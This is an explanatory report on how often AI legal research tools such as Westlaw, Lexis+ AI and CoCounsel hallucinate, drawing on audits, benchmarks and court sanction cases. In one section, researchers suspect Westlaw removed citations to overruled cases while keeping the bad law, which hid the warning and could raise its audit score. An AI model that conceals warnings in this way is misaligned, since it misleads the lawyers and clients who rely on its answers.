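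These shares are hard to compare between tools because each is a share of that tool's own errors, and Westlaw made nearly twice as many as Lexis+ AI. Multiplying each share by the tool's hallucination rate gives the share of all questions that each cause affected. Naive retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, and inapplicable authority on about 6% and 8%. Reasoning errors affected about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. The difference between the two products therefore came almost entirely from how the model reasoned about the documents, and better search alone would have left most of Westlaw's errors in place.

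### Statements without their overruled source

Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One question concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which allows a court hearing an equity claim, such as a request for an injunction, to settle related legal claims too. Westlaw stated the rule correctly with a citation, then added an exception without one. The wording of the exception appeared in a 2003 Missouri appeals decision listed in the search results under the answer, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point in 2004.

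The researchers suspect that the product wrote its answer first and then added citations, omitting those to any case with a red flag in KeyCite, the Westlaw citator. None of the answers they graded cited a red-flagged case, though some discussed such cases without a citation. The researchers could not confirm their suspicion because Thomson Reuters had published too little about the product's design.

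If they are right, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answers left the bad law in and removed only the citation, whose red flag would have warned a lawyer to be careful. The lawyer then had nothing to click on, and the statement looked like ordinary background. Leaving out the citation could also improve the tool's score, since the audit graded a true statement without a source as incomplete rather than hallucinated.

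### The dispute over the first version

The first version of the audit, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main assistant. It compared Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. According to the announcement reprinted in infoDOCKET's *New Findings* (2024), both companies' tools produced incorrect information more than 17% of the time. LexisNexis soon used the results in advertising, saying on its website that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product.

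Critics objected that this compared a general research tool with a search of how-to guides. In a statement quoted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters said that researching cases and statutes with Ask Practical Law AI was "not its intended use." Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw's assistant the question about Justice Ginsburg and got the right answer. Ambrogi, who wrote the LawSites article, added that the paper had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without making clear that he was talking about Westlaw, which the researchers hadn't tested.

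The criticism of the comparison was fair, but Thomson Reuters was largely responsible for the gap in it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the paper's authors, said the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant. Magesh and colleagues also noted that the company marketed Practical Law for general legal research. Ho told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that companies claiming their systems do not hallucinate have a responsibility to provide evidence.

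Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to Westlaw's AI tool after the paper came out, and they ran the same questions on it between May 23 and 27. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool, which critics had wanted them to test, hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Lambert's result on a single question was not representative of the other 202. *AI on Trial*, a summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts Westlaw's rate at "more than 34%", but the counts in the paper work out to 32.7%. One critic of the first version called the revised paper "rigorous and insightful" in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024).

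LexisNexis also disputed the result for its tool. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that the company's analysis showed a much lower rate and that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination. He also said they had never contacted the company and had tested Lexis+ AI before a major upgrade in late April. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results do not cover the upgraded version.

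### Hard questions and everyday use

In response to the retest, Mike Dahn wrote on Thomson Reuters's Legal Current blog that internal testing had shown Westlaw's assistant to be about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled any disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with the audit's 42%.

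Dahn suggested that the audit included types of question that Westlaw's users rarely or never ask. He didn't say which, and the post gave neither the company's test questions nor its definition of accuracy. But the audit's counts allow a rough check. The least typical questions are probably those with a false premise, those about a case's author, year or citation, those about how one Supreme Court case treated another, and ten that began with an irrelevant passage. Removing these leaves 120 questions, on topics such as legal rules, bar exam problems, circuit splits and local rules. Westlaw hallucinated on 48 of them, which raises its rate from 33% to 40%. GPT-4, with no database, also hallucinated on 48. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 20, or 17%.

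Unusual types of question therefore don't explain Westlaw's poor result. Westlaw also made errors on easier material, hallucinating on nine of 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the fair use factors. GPT-4 hallucinated on one of these questions and Lexis+ AI on none.

Dahn could still be right that Westlaw did better in daily use. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, both to test the vendors' claim to have solved the hallucination problem and because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled or changing. One wrong answer in three on such questions refutes that claim, but Magesh and colleagues state that their rate is not an estimate of how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. Estimating that would require a sample of lawyers' actual questions, which only the vendors have.

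With 202 questions, chance alone could move Lexis's 17% by about five points in either direction and Westlaw's 33% by six or seven. The products also changed during testing, and the same question can produce a different answer the next day. The researchers kept a random half of the questions private so that future models couldn't memorize the test. But they had already typed every question into the vendors' own systems, and they warn that a vendor could fix the published errors without fixing the underlying problem. Access is another obstacle for later audits. A speaker at a 2025 meeting of law librarians said that vendors rarely allow access to the systems behind their products, which now combine several models, according to LawSites' *At Law Librarians' Annual Meeting, Panel Tackles the Challenge of Benchmarking AI* (2025).

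The vendors' later replies shifted from how many errors there were to how much they matter. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, divided errors into wrong references in correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and answers that are wrong throughout. He considered wrong references low-risk because a lawyer who reads the cited source will notice them. He argued that a stray wrong statement is often noticeable too, because it contradicts the rest of the answer. He conceded that answers that are wrong throughout are more dangerous, since checking their sources does not always reveal the problem, but said they were quite rare in Thomson Reuters' tests. Raghu Ramanathan, the head of the company's legal business, acknowledged that no legal research product built on a language model is 100% accurate, and argued that one-dimensional scores are a poor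 measure of a product's value (Thomson Reuters (2025)).

Magesh and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They consider misused sources potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the answer to notice the error. The two sides largely agree about what a careful reader would find but disagree about how many lawyers read that carefully, which neither had tested. Magesh and colleagues graded answers without observing any users, and Dahn relied on what customers had said they would do.

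Dahn and the researchers agreed that lawyers must check every answer. Dahn wrote that this would be true even if errors fell to 1%, because nothing marks the wrong answers. Customers had by then asked Westlaw's assistant more than 1.5 million questions, so even the company's own figure of 90% accuracy would imply about 150,000 inaccurate answers.

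## How accurate have legal research tools been since 2025?

In October 2025 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published *VLAIR*, a test of four products on 200 questions about U.S. law. The products were ChatGPT and three specialist research tools from smaller vendors, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers also answered the questions without generative AI, and every product outscored them. The test did not include Westlaw, Lexis or Vincent, and there is much less public evidence about how those products have performed since 2024.

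### How the products and the lawyers scored

Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss wrote questions typical of private practice and supplied reference answers and the sources a good answer should cite. Vals collected the products' answers in July 2025 and allowed no follow-up questions. The lawyers came from a U.S. firm, had two weeks to answer, and could use any research tool that didn't use generative AI.

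Vals then removed details that revealed who had produced each answer and gave the answer to at least two graders, who were lawyers or law librarians. The graders had the reference answers, so they didn't need to research the law themselves, but they could have missed a false statement on a point the reference answer didn't cover.

Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, citation quality for 40%, and clarity for 10%. The products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT 80%, while the lawyers averaged 71%, according to LawSites.

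Having a legal database gave the specialist tools no advantage in accuracy, but it seemed to help with citations. The specialist tools averaged 76% for citation quality, compared with 70% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's citations were better only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searches the web by default while legal products often search only their own collections. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack did not answer four questions and Midpage did not answer three.

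Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions about more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. There were only 14 such questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer named three, including Colorado, which had repealed its law effective July 1, 2025. None of the specialist tools found all three. ChatGPT correctly found the two states whose laws were still in force, but it cited only an article about them.

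The study's questions were also more clearly framed than many real ones, because each included an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure the upper bound of performance because an expert has already selected the relevant facts and framed the question. They accept that such scores may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer uses the tool. People without a lawyer often leave out important facts or start from a mistaken idea of the law, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the tools would serve them.

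### Why 80% accuracy does not mean 20% hallucinations

The graders gave each answer zero to three points for accuracy. A correct answer with no factual errors and at most minor omissions received three. An answer with the right conclusion received two if its errors or omissions were minor and one if they cast doubt on the whole answer. A wrong or missing answer received zero. The accuracy score is the average as a percentage of three points.

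Different sets of answers can produce the same average. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions, each scored out of three points. If 80 answers receive three points and 20 receive zero, the score is 80%. The score is also 80% if 40 answers receive three points and 60 receive two, but in that case every answer reaches the right conclusion. With a score of 80%, between 20 and 60 answers could therefore have lost points.

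Even counting the answers that lost points would not give the hallucination rate. Some answers lost points for a false detail, which Magesh and colleagues would count as a hallucination, but others only left something out, which they would not. A misgrounded answer could also earn full marks for accuracy, because the graders scored citations separately.

The citation scores are more lenient on outdated law than the 2024 audit was. An answer could receive two of the three points even if it cited a law that had since been amended or replaced, whereas the audit counted reliance on outdated authority as a hallucination. The overall score reflects citation problems even less, since a correct, clearly written answer with no citations would receive 60%.

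The Vals results therefore can't show whether hallucinations have become less common since the 2024 audit. The two studies also tested different products on different questions, and the audit's questions were deliberately hard.

### Errors in the lawyers' own research

Lawyers researching without AI also make mistakes, and in this study they scored 71%. A law firm deciding whether to use a tool that scores 80% needs to know how its own lawyers would do without it. LawSites reports that the lawyers in the study took about 23 minutes per question, while the products answered in seconds or minutes.

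But the lawyers lost many of their points because their answers were brief. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations or trade associations. The reference answer was that it generally does not, with exceptions for organizations that bring their members economic benefits. The lawyers cited the definition in the statute and one court ruling with little explanation, and scored 18%. The AI products described the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%.

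The lawyers did much better on a question about whether California law gives a right of rescission or triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". They understood it was about securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products answered it as a real estate question, and the products' scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

Vals found that the lawyers scored lower on average than the AI products but received fewer zeros, so they were less likely to fail completely. A lawyer relying on someone else's research might prefer a short, correct answer to a fuller one that is more likely to be wrong.

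Vals also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they did better. Across 200 questions, these margins would give the products an average lead of about 21 points, but their lead in the overall scores is between five and nine. Vals may have calculated the margins differently, and the overall scores are a safer guide.

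The lawyers may not have been doing their best work either. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* points out that they had no strong incentive to keep researching and apparently no supervising partner to send weak answers back. Their 71% is one group's score under these conditions, and lawyers preparing a major appeal could do better.

### The missing vendors

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval, and the vendor can withdraw the product before publication. In return, Vals gets access to the product and can check that it is working as intended. The vendors don't see the questions in advance. Vals discloses that at least one participant was a customer.

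The three largest AI legal research platforms did not appear in the results. Spokespeople for Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told LawSites that their companies had not opted into the study, but did not say why. vLex agreed to have Vincent tested but withdrew before publication. Its spokesperson said that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools and that vLex would consider joining future studies that suited it better.

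Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one "big player" took part and then kept its results private. The site did not name the company, but the description fits vLex. Artificial Lawyer suggested that large vendors have more to lose from a public comparison, even if they trail a competitor by only one percentage point. Some vendors had also complained that earlier studies' results were out of date by publication. In this case, the gap between testing and publication was three months for every participant.

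If vendors are more likely to withdraw after poor results, the average published score will be higher than the average for all the products tested. For example, if five products score 60%, 70%, 75%, 78% and 80%, their average is about 73%, but the published average is about 78% if the two weakest withdraw. A vendor's withdrawal doesn't prove that its product did badly, however.

LexisNexis had its product evaluated for Vals's first report, in February 2025, but withdrew it from the published sections, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). That report covered tasks such as summarizing documents and extracting data from them. Vals put legal research aside for a separate study, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals says that vendors that had signed up for legal research the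 first time chose not to be included in the later study.

Thomson Reuters stayed in the February study, and its *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* now advertises that CoCounsel's average of 79.5% was the highest of any participating vendor. That average covers four tasks, none of which was legal research, so it isn't evidence of how accurately CoCounsel does legal research.

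### Westlaw and Lexis on fifty-state surveys

In March 2026, a Stanford team published results for Westlaw and Lexis products, but only for their fifty-state survey features, which show how every state deals with the same legal issue. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both advertise AI tools that produce these surveys in minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on state unemployment insurance law. Co-author Daniel Ho also worked on the 2024 audit.

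The team used LaborBench, a benchmark of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state has a particular rule. The questions are based on a survey that lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. The researchers also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop.

| Tool | Correct answers | Existing rules found | "Yes" answers that were correct |
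| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI with Protégé | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw found most of the rules in the survey but also reported many that did not exist. For example, it reported that Alaska can deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, but the provisions it cited dealt with recovering food stamps and with child support, and neither authorized the deduction. Lexis had the opposite problem and missed 71% of the rules.

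Lexis was also inconsistent. When 24 questions were repeated with three states selected at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers changed and its accuracy on these questions rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw answered yes to all 24 both times and was wrong on seven.

The comparison put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background and definitions. Lexis accepted 5,000 characters and received the full text. Some of Westlaw's errors may come from the shortened questions, although lawyers using its tool would face the same limit.

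The Labor Department's answers also contained errors. The researchers checked 181 rules that STARA appeared to have invented and found that 135 were real, including nine from Michigan. The government's lawyers had missed them despite spending months on the survey. Correcting the department's answers raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

The researchers didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, because Westlaw had nearly 600 apparent false positives to check. On three sample topics, only five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were actually right, so a full correction would probably raise its score only a little. The same correction could lower Lexis's score, since some of the "no" answers counted as correct would turn out to be missed rules. STARA's 92% is therefore not directly comparable with the uncorrected scores for Westlaw and Lexis.

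These results are also weak evidence about the accuracy of the two companies' main research assistants, which answer many other kinds of question. Both companies have since changed their products, and Thomson Reuters released its rebuilt CoCounsel Legal five months after the paper appeared.

No public, independent study in the research literature has repeated the 2024 audit on the current Westlaw and Lexis assistants. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which reviewed that literature in July 2026, describes a small number of studies that measure different tasks and appear slowly while the products change quickly. Law librarians and firms also compare tools for their own use, and a review of academic papers could easily miss that work.

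### General models and vendors' own tests in 2026

Vals has since developed a harder test called Legal Research Bench. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training AI models, describes its design. The benchmark has 413 questions on U.S. law, with about half held back for testing. Working as an agent, a model has up to three hours to search case law and the web, read documents and write an answer. Another model, GPT-5.4, then grades the answer against a list of points written by experts.

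An answer passes only if it meets every point on the list, because a partly correct legal answer can look sound while omitting something critical. This makes the scores much lower than an average of partial marks would be. An answer with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten points would pass only about 60% of the time. A score on this benchmark therefore can't be compared with the 80% accuracy scores from 2025. The benchmark also gives every model the same search tools, so it doesn't test the databases and software that CoCounsel or Protégé would add.

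The best general models do well on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks that don't test whether a model can find and cite the right authority. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56% on October 1, 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was less than half a point behind, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*.

General models are worse at directing people to local services than at explaining the law. Vals and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first source of help for people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026).

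There is little reliable evidence about Harvey. In the forum post *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, a user posting as Guest reported that a Singapore benchmark gave Harvey 7.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 39.2%. The post does not explain the questions or the grading, so these figures can't support a conclusion about either product.

Thomson Reuters also runs its own tests of CoCounsel Legal. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the tool's performance on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel AI reliability. Tests like this may reflect lawyers' work better than academic questions do, but the company selling the product also chose the tasks and the standard for success.

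### What changes when a model has the statute

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) gives some idea of how much it helps a model to be given the right law. The study tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 21 essay questions. All three models are old, and the newest, o3, dates from April 2025.

In one version of the test, the models saw sample questions and answers before writing their own. In another, they also received the text of the relevant statutes, which a legally trained member of the team had selected by hand. This was like using a RAG system whose search always finds the right statutes. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent mentioned in the answers.

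| Model | False mentions, with sample answers only | False mentions, with statutes added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.6% | 5.1% |

The statutes helped Claude 3 Opus most, cutting its false mentions from 53 to 18. GPT-4o's rate fell slightly, but its number of false mentions rose from 16 to 17 because it mentioned more laws and precedents overall. The fall in the rates may partly reflect a change in what the models cited. Across the study, 67% of precedent mentions were false, compared with 15% of statute mentions. A model that copied more of the statutes it was given would therefore have a lower overall rate even if it made as many mistakes about precedents.

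The experts who graded the essays also commented on many of them. With the statutes added, the share of commented answers criticized for missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34% to 17%. The share criticized for how they applied the law to the facts hardly changed, falling from 31% to 28%. The best combination, Claude 3 Opus with the statutes, averaged only 37 points out of 100.

The experiment separates stating the law from applying it, while a product's overall score combines the two. Supplying the right text helped these models state the law correctly, but they still struggled to apply it. Newer models reason much better, so the size of this problem has probably changed by 2026. The study also supplied only statutes, and much of the difficulty in American law is finding and reading precedents.

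### Errors that have become rarer and errors that persist

Invented citations are much less common than they were in 2023, even when a general model writes the document. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked more than 8,000 case citations from eight generations of ChatGPT models. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the citation belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

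Linking each citation to a legal database should prevent most of these errors, but misgrounded answers remain. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who said the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" in the answer. The lawyer gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tool might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case that does not support that claim. This is one lawyer's experience and gives no error rate, but it matches the misgrounded answers in the 2024 audit and Westlaw's answer about food stamps in Alaska.

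Models also still tend to choose the closest available authority when the right one is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 5,314 passages from court opinions that cite a case and state its holding. Demir removed the holding from each passage and asked models to pick it from a list of five or say that none was right. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct choice with a similar holding from another case.

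| Model | Picked a wrong holding when the right one was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% |

Except for GPT-4o-mini, these models are recent, but they are small, cheap versions that Demir ran with little reasoning and no search. A research product built on a stronger model could do much better. The test is still relevant because a search can also return cases on the right subject without the one that answers the question. Claude Haiku 5.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o-mini at finding the correct holding when it was on the list (75% to 67%), but it was almost as likely to pick a wrong one when the correct holding was missing.

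Even a system designed around statutes can still return outdated law. STARA reported that Michigan calculates unemployment benefits from a worker's average weekly wage after tax. The state's code contains that rule, but it applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The researchers note that their question did not say whether expired rules should count, but a lawyer asking about current law would usually assume that they don't.

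Omissions are harder to notice than these errors because they leave nothing to check. Some states give people who have not earned enough in the usual period another way to qualify for unemployment benefits. The Labor Department's survey lists 38 such states, and Lexis found 15. A lawyer could open every citation in the Lexis answer and still not learn about the other 23.

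## Do lawyers catch the errors before they reach a court?

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the lawyers had trouble finding federal cases through their limited research subscription. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

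Looking up any of the six citations would have exposed the problem. Lawyers have since filed AI errors in hundreds of other American cases, so they don't catch all of them. But the share they do catch can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody records the errors that lawyers correct before filing or knows how many filed errors go unnoticed.

### The growing list of court cases

Charlotin adds a case to the database when a court or tribunal finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. A few entries concern AI use that one side alleged and nobody confirmed. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

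The database had 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 486 in October 2025, according to Cronkite News (2025). It had 1,333 by April 2026. Demir found 2,203 on October 19, 2026, more than half of them from that year. The database grew by almost five cases a day between mid-May and mid-October 2026.

Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 US cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported a similar split in June. People without a lawyer usually have no access to Westlaw or Lexis and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, so their filings are weak evidence of how well lawyers check.

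The number of lawyers' cases has also grown quickly. Vaquill counted four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 12.

In 933 of the 2,203 cases, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a statement it does not support, according to Demir. One filing often contains several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. In Arizona, a judge found in August 2025 that 12 of the 19 cases in a lawyer's brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Cronkite News reports that three of the invented cases had case numbers and the initials of judges who sit on that court, so they would have looked familiar to a local lawyer.

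### The lawyers and their tools

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases involving lawyers that were in the database in October 2025. The cases involved 129 law firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000.

Solo and small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for many of these cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. The figures therefore don't show that lawyers in small firms are worse at checking. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. Pfefferkorn does, however, point to small firms' heavy caseloads and thin support staff as likely reasons for the errors.

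Getting caught once did not always make lawyers more careful. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, and one, a family court lawyer, appeared in four within 30 days.

Courts often don't learn which tool a lawyer used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. ChatGPT or another GPT model was named in about 57 of these, Claude in 14, and a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis, in roughly 30 to 40.

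The legal products appear in the entries a little more than half as often as ChatGPT. Among the Texas attorneys who use AI, the ratio is similar, with about half as many reporting that they use Westlaw or CoCounsel as ChatGPT. This comparison gives no sign that lawyers who use specialist tools file fewer errors, but it is weak evidence because four in five entries name no tool, and a lawyer who relied on a respected legal product has more reason to tell the court than one who relied on a free chatbot.

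### Six hours on a CoCounsel draft

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of how a lawyer can work on an AI draft for hours and still miss its errors. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes in Kentucky. The trial court applied a role enhancement, which raised his recommended sentence, because it found that he had led others in the crimes. Farris appealed, and his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, stayed on for the appeal. Howe had a 40-year career and no disciplinary record.

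A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to it in the same file. He prepared a second brief, replying to the government, in the same way.

The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every source the brief cited was real, but the judges found that three quotations did not appear in the cited sources and that the brief misdescribed the holdings of two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The table shows which part of a cite-check would have caught each error.

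| Source | What the brief claimed | What the court found | Check that would have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines | It states that "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant | The quotation does not exist | Comparing the quotation |
| *Washington* | It states that "simply facilitating the offense" is not enough | The quotation does not exist | Comparing the quotation |
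| *Anthony* | It states that there was no evidence the defendant directed anyone | The quotation does not exist | Comparing the quotation |
| *Washington* | The court reversed a role enhancement | The court upheld it | Reading the holding |
| *Anthony* | The court set aside an enhancement because the defendant had not directed anyone | The court set it aside over a counting rule, and the defendant had admitted directing others | Reading the holding and comparing the facts |

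Howe would not have caught any of these errors by confirming that the sources existed or by using a citator, which does not compare a case with a lawyer's description of it. To catch them, Howe needed to open the two decisions. Searching *Anthony* for the quoted words would have shown that they were missing, and reading a few pages around the supposed quotation could also have revealed the defendant's admission.

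The judges also looked for similar wording in other authorities and found none, so Howe had not attached a genuine quotation to the wrong case. Two of the false quotations reappeared in the reply brief. In the opinion, the judges say they discovered the errors on their own, and they mention no warning from the prosecution.

Howe admitted that he had not adequately checked the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

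Demir reports a case similar to *Farris*. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### When a second lawyer also misses the error

Law firms often have a second person review important work, but this doesn't always catch the errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, filed a document containing hallucinated citations. A second review at the firm also missed them, and opposing counsel found them. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* mentions the firm as an example of how these cases occur at firms of different sizes.

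In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a brief, and lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, incorporated it into the brief without checking its citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes in the case, found the brief persuasive enough to look up the authorities, and only then learned that some were fake. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and wrote that the false material had nearly ended up in a judicial order.

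Each firm could easily have assumed that the other had done the checking. The same thing can happen with local counsel, lawyers who are admitted in a particular court and help an outside firm file there. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge in Delaware found AI-generated authorities in a brief and fined two attorneys $3,000. The judge did not fine local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. But Vaquill's sanctions tracker lists an order from another court that disqualified two local counsel from a case and fined them $1,000 each.

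In *Lnu v. Blanche*, an immigration case before the Ninth Circuit, unlicensed law graduates wrote a firm's legal arguments, and the firm's attorneys did not check the citations. The briefs cited several cases that did not exist and badly misrepresented real ones.

Experienced lawyers under time pressure can also miss errors. In May 2026, three lawyers for a former Homeland Security official apologized to a federal judge for false quotations in a motion. One of them, a partner, had drafted the motion with Claude because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

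### Corrections that leave the error in place

Some lawyers have failed to fix an error even after someone pointed it out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist, then submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 employees. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, but the court did not sanction the firm.

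In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law the cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. The financial penalties came to $110,204, the largest Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer.

Both corrections addressed only the citation. A false citation usually supports a statement that the client's argument depends on, so a lawyer who removes the citation still has to check whether the statement is true. Removing the citation can also make an error in the statement harder to notice, as with the Westlaw answers that repeated overruled law without naming the case it came from.

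Other lawyers noticed the errors and hid them. A Colorado lawyer found fake citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and later blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day but had to serve only 90 days, with the rest on hold during probation. The case involved dishonesty as well as a failure to check.

Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction, such as a suspension or a referral for discipline, and 158 with a financial penalty or an order to pay legal fees. The median amount was $3,000. Courts often treat what a lawyer does after the errors are found as more serious than the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers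 in *Lnu* for six months, mainly because they had repeatedly misled the court about the errors.

### Errors that opponents and judges find or miss

Once a lawyer has filed a false citation, the opposing lawyers are the next people likely to notice it. They have good reason to look, because exposing a fake case can discredit the other side's argument. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out false citations and that judges sometimes find them.

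In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York case, lawyers for one defendant found many false citations in a brief filed by another. According to *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026), they first asked the lawyer responsible for a correction and wrote to the court only after the lawyer did nothing. The lawyer then filed more AI-generated documents.

Finding the errors can be expensive. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found false AI citations in the attorney's filings, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

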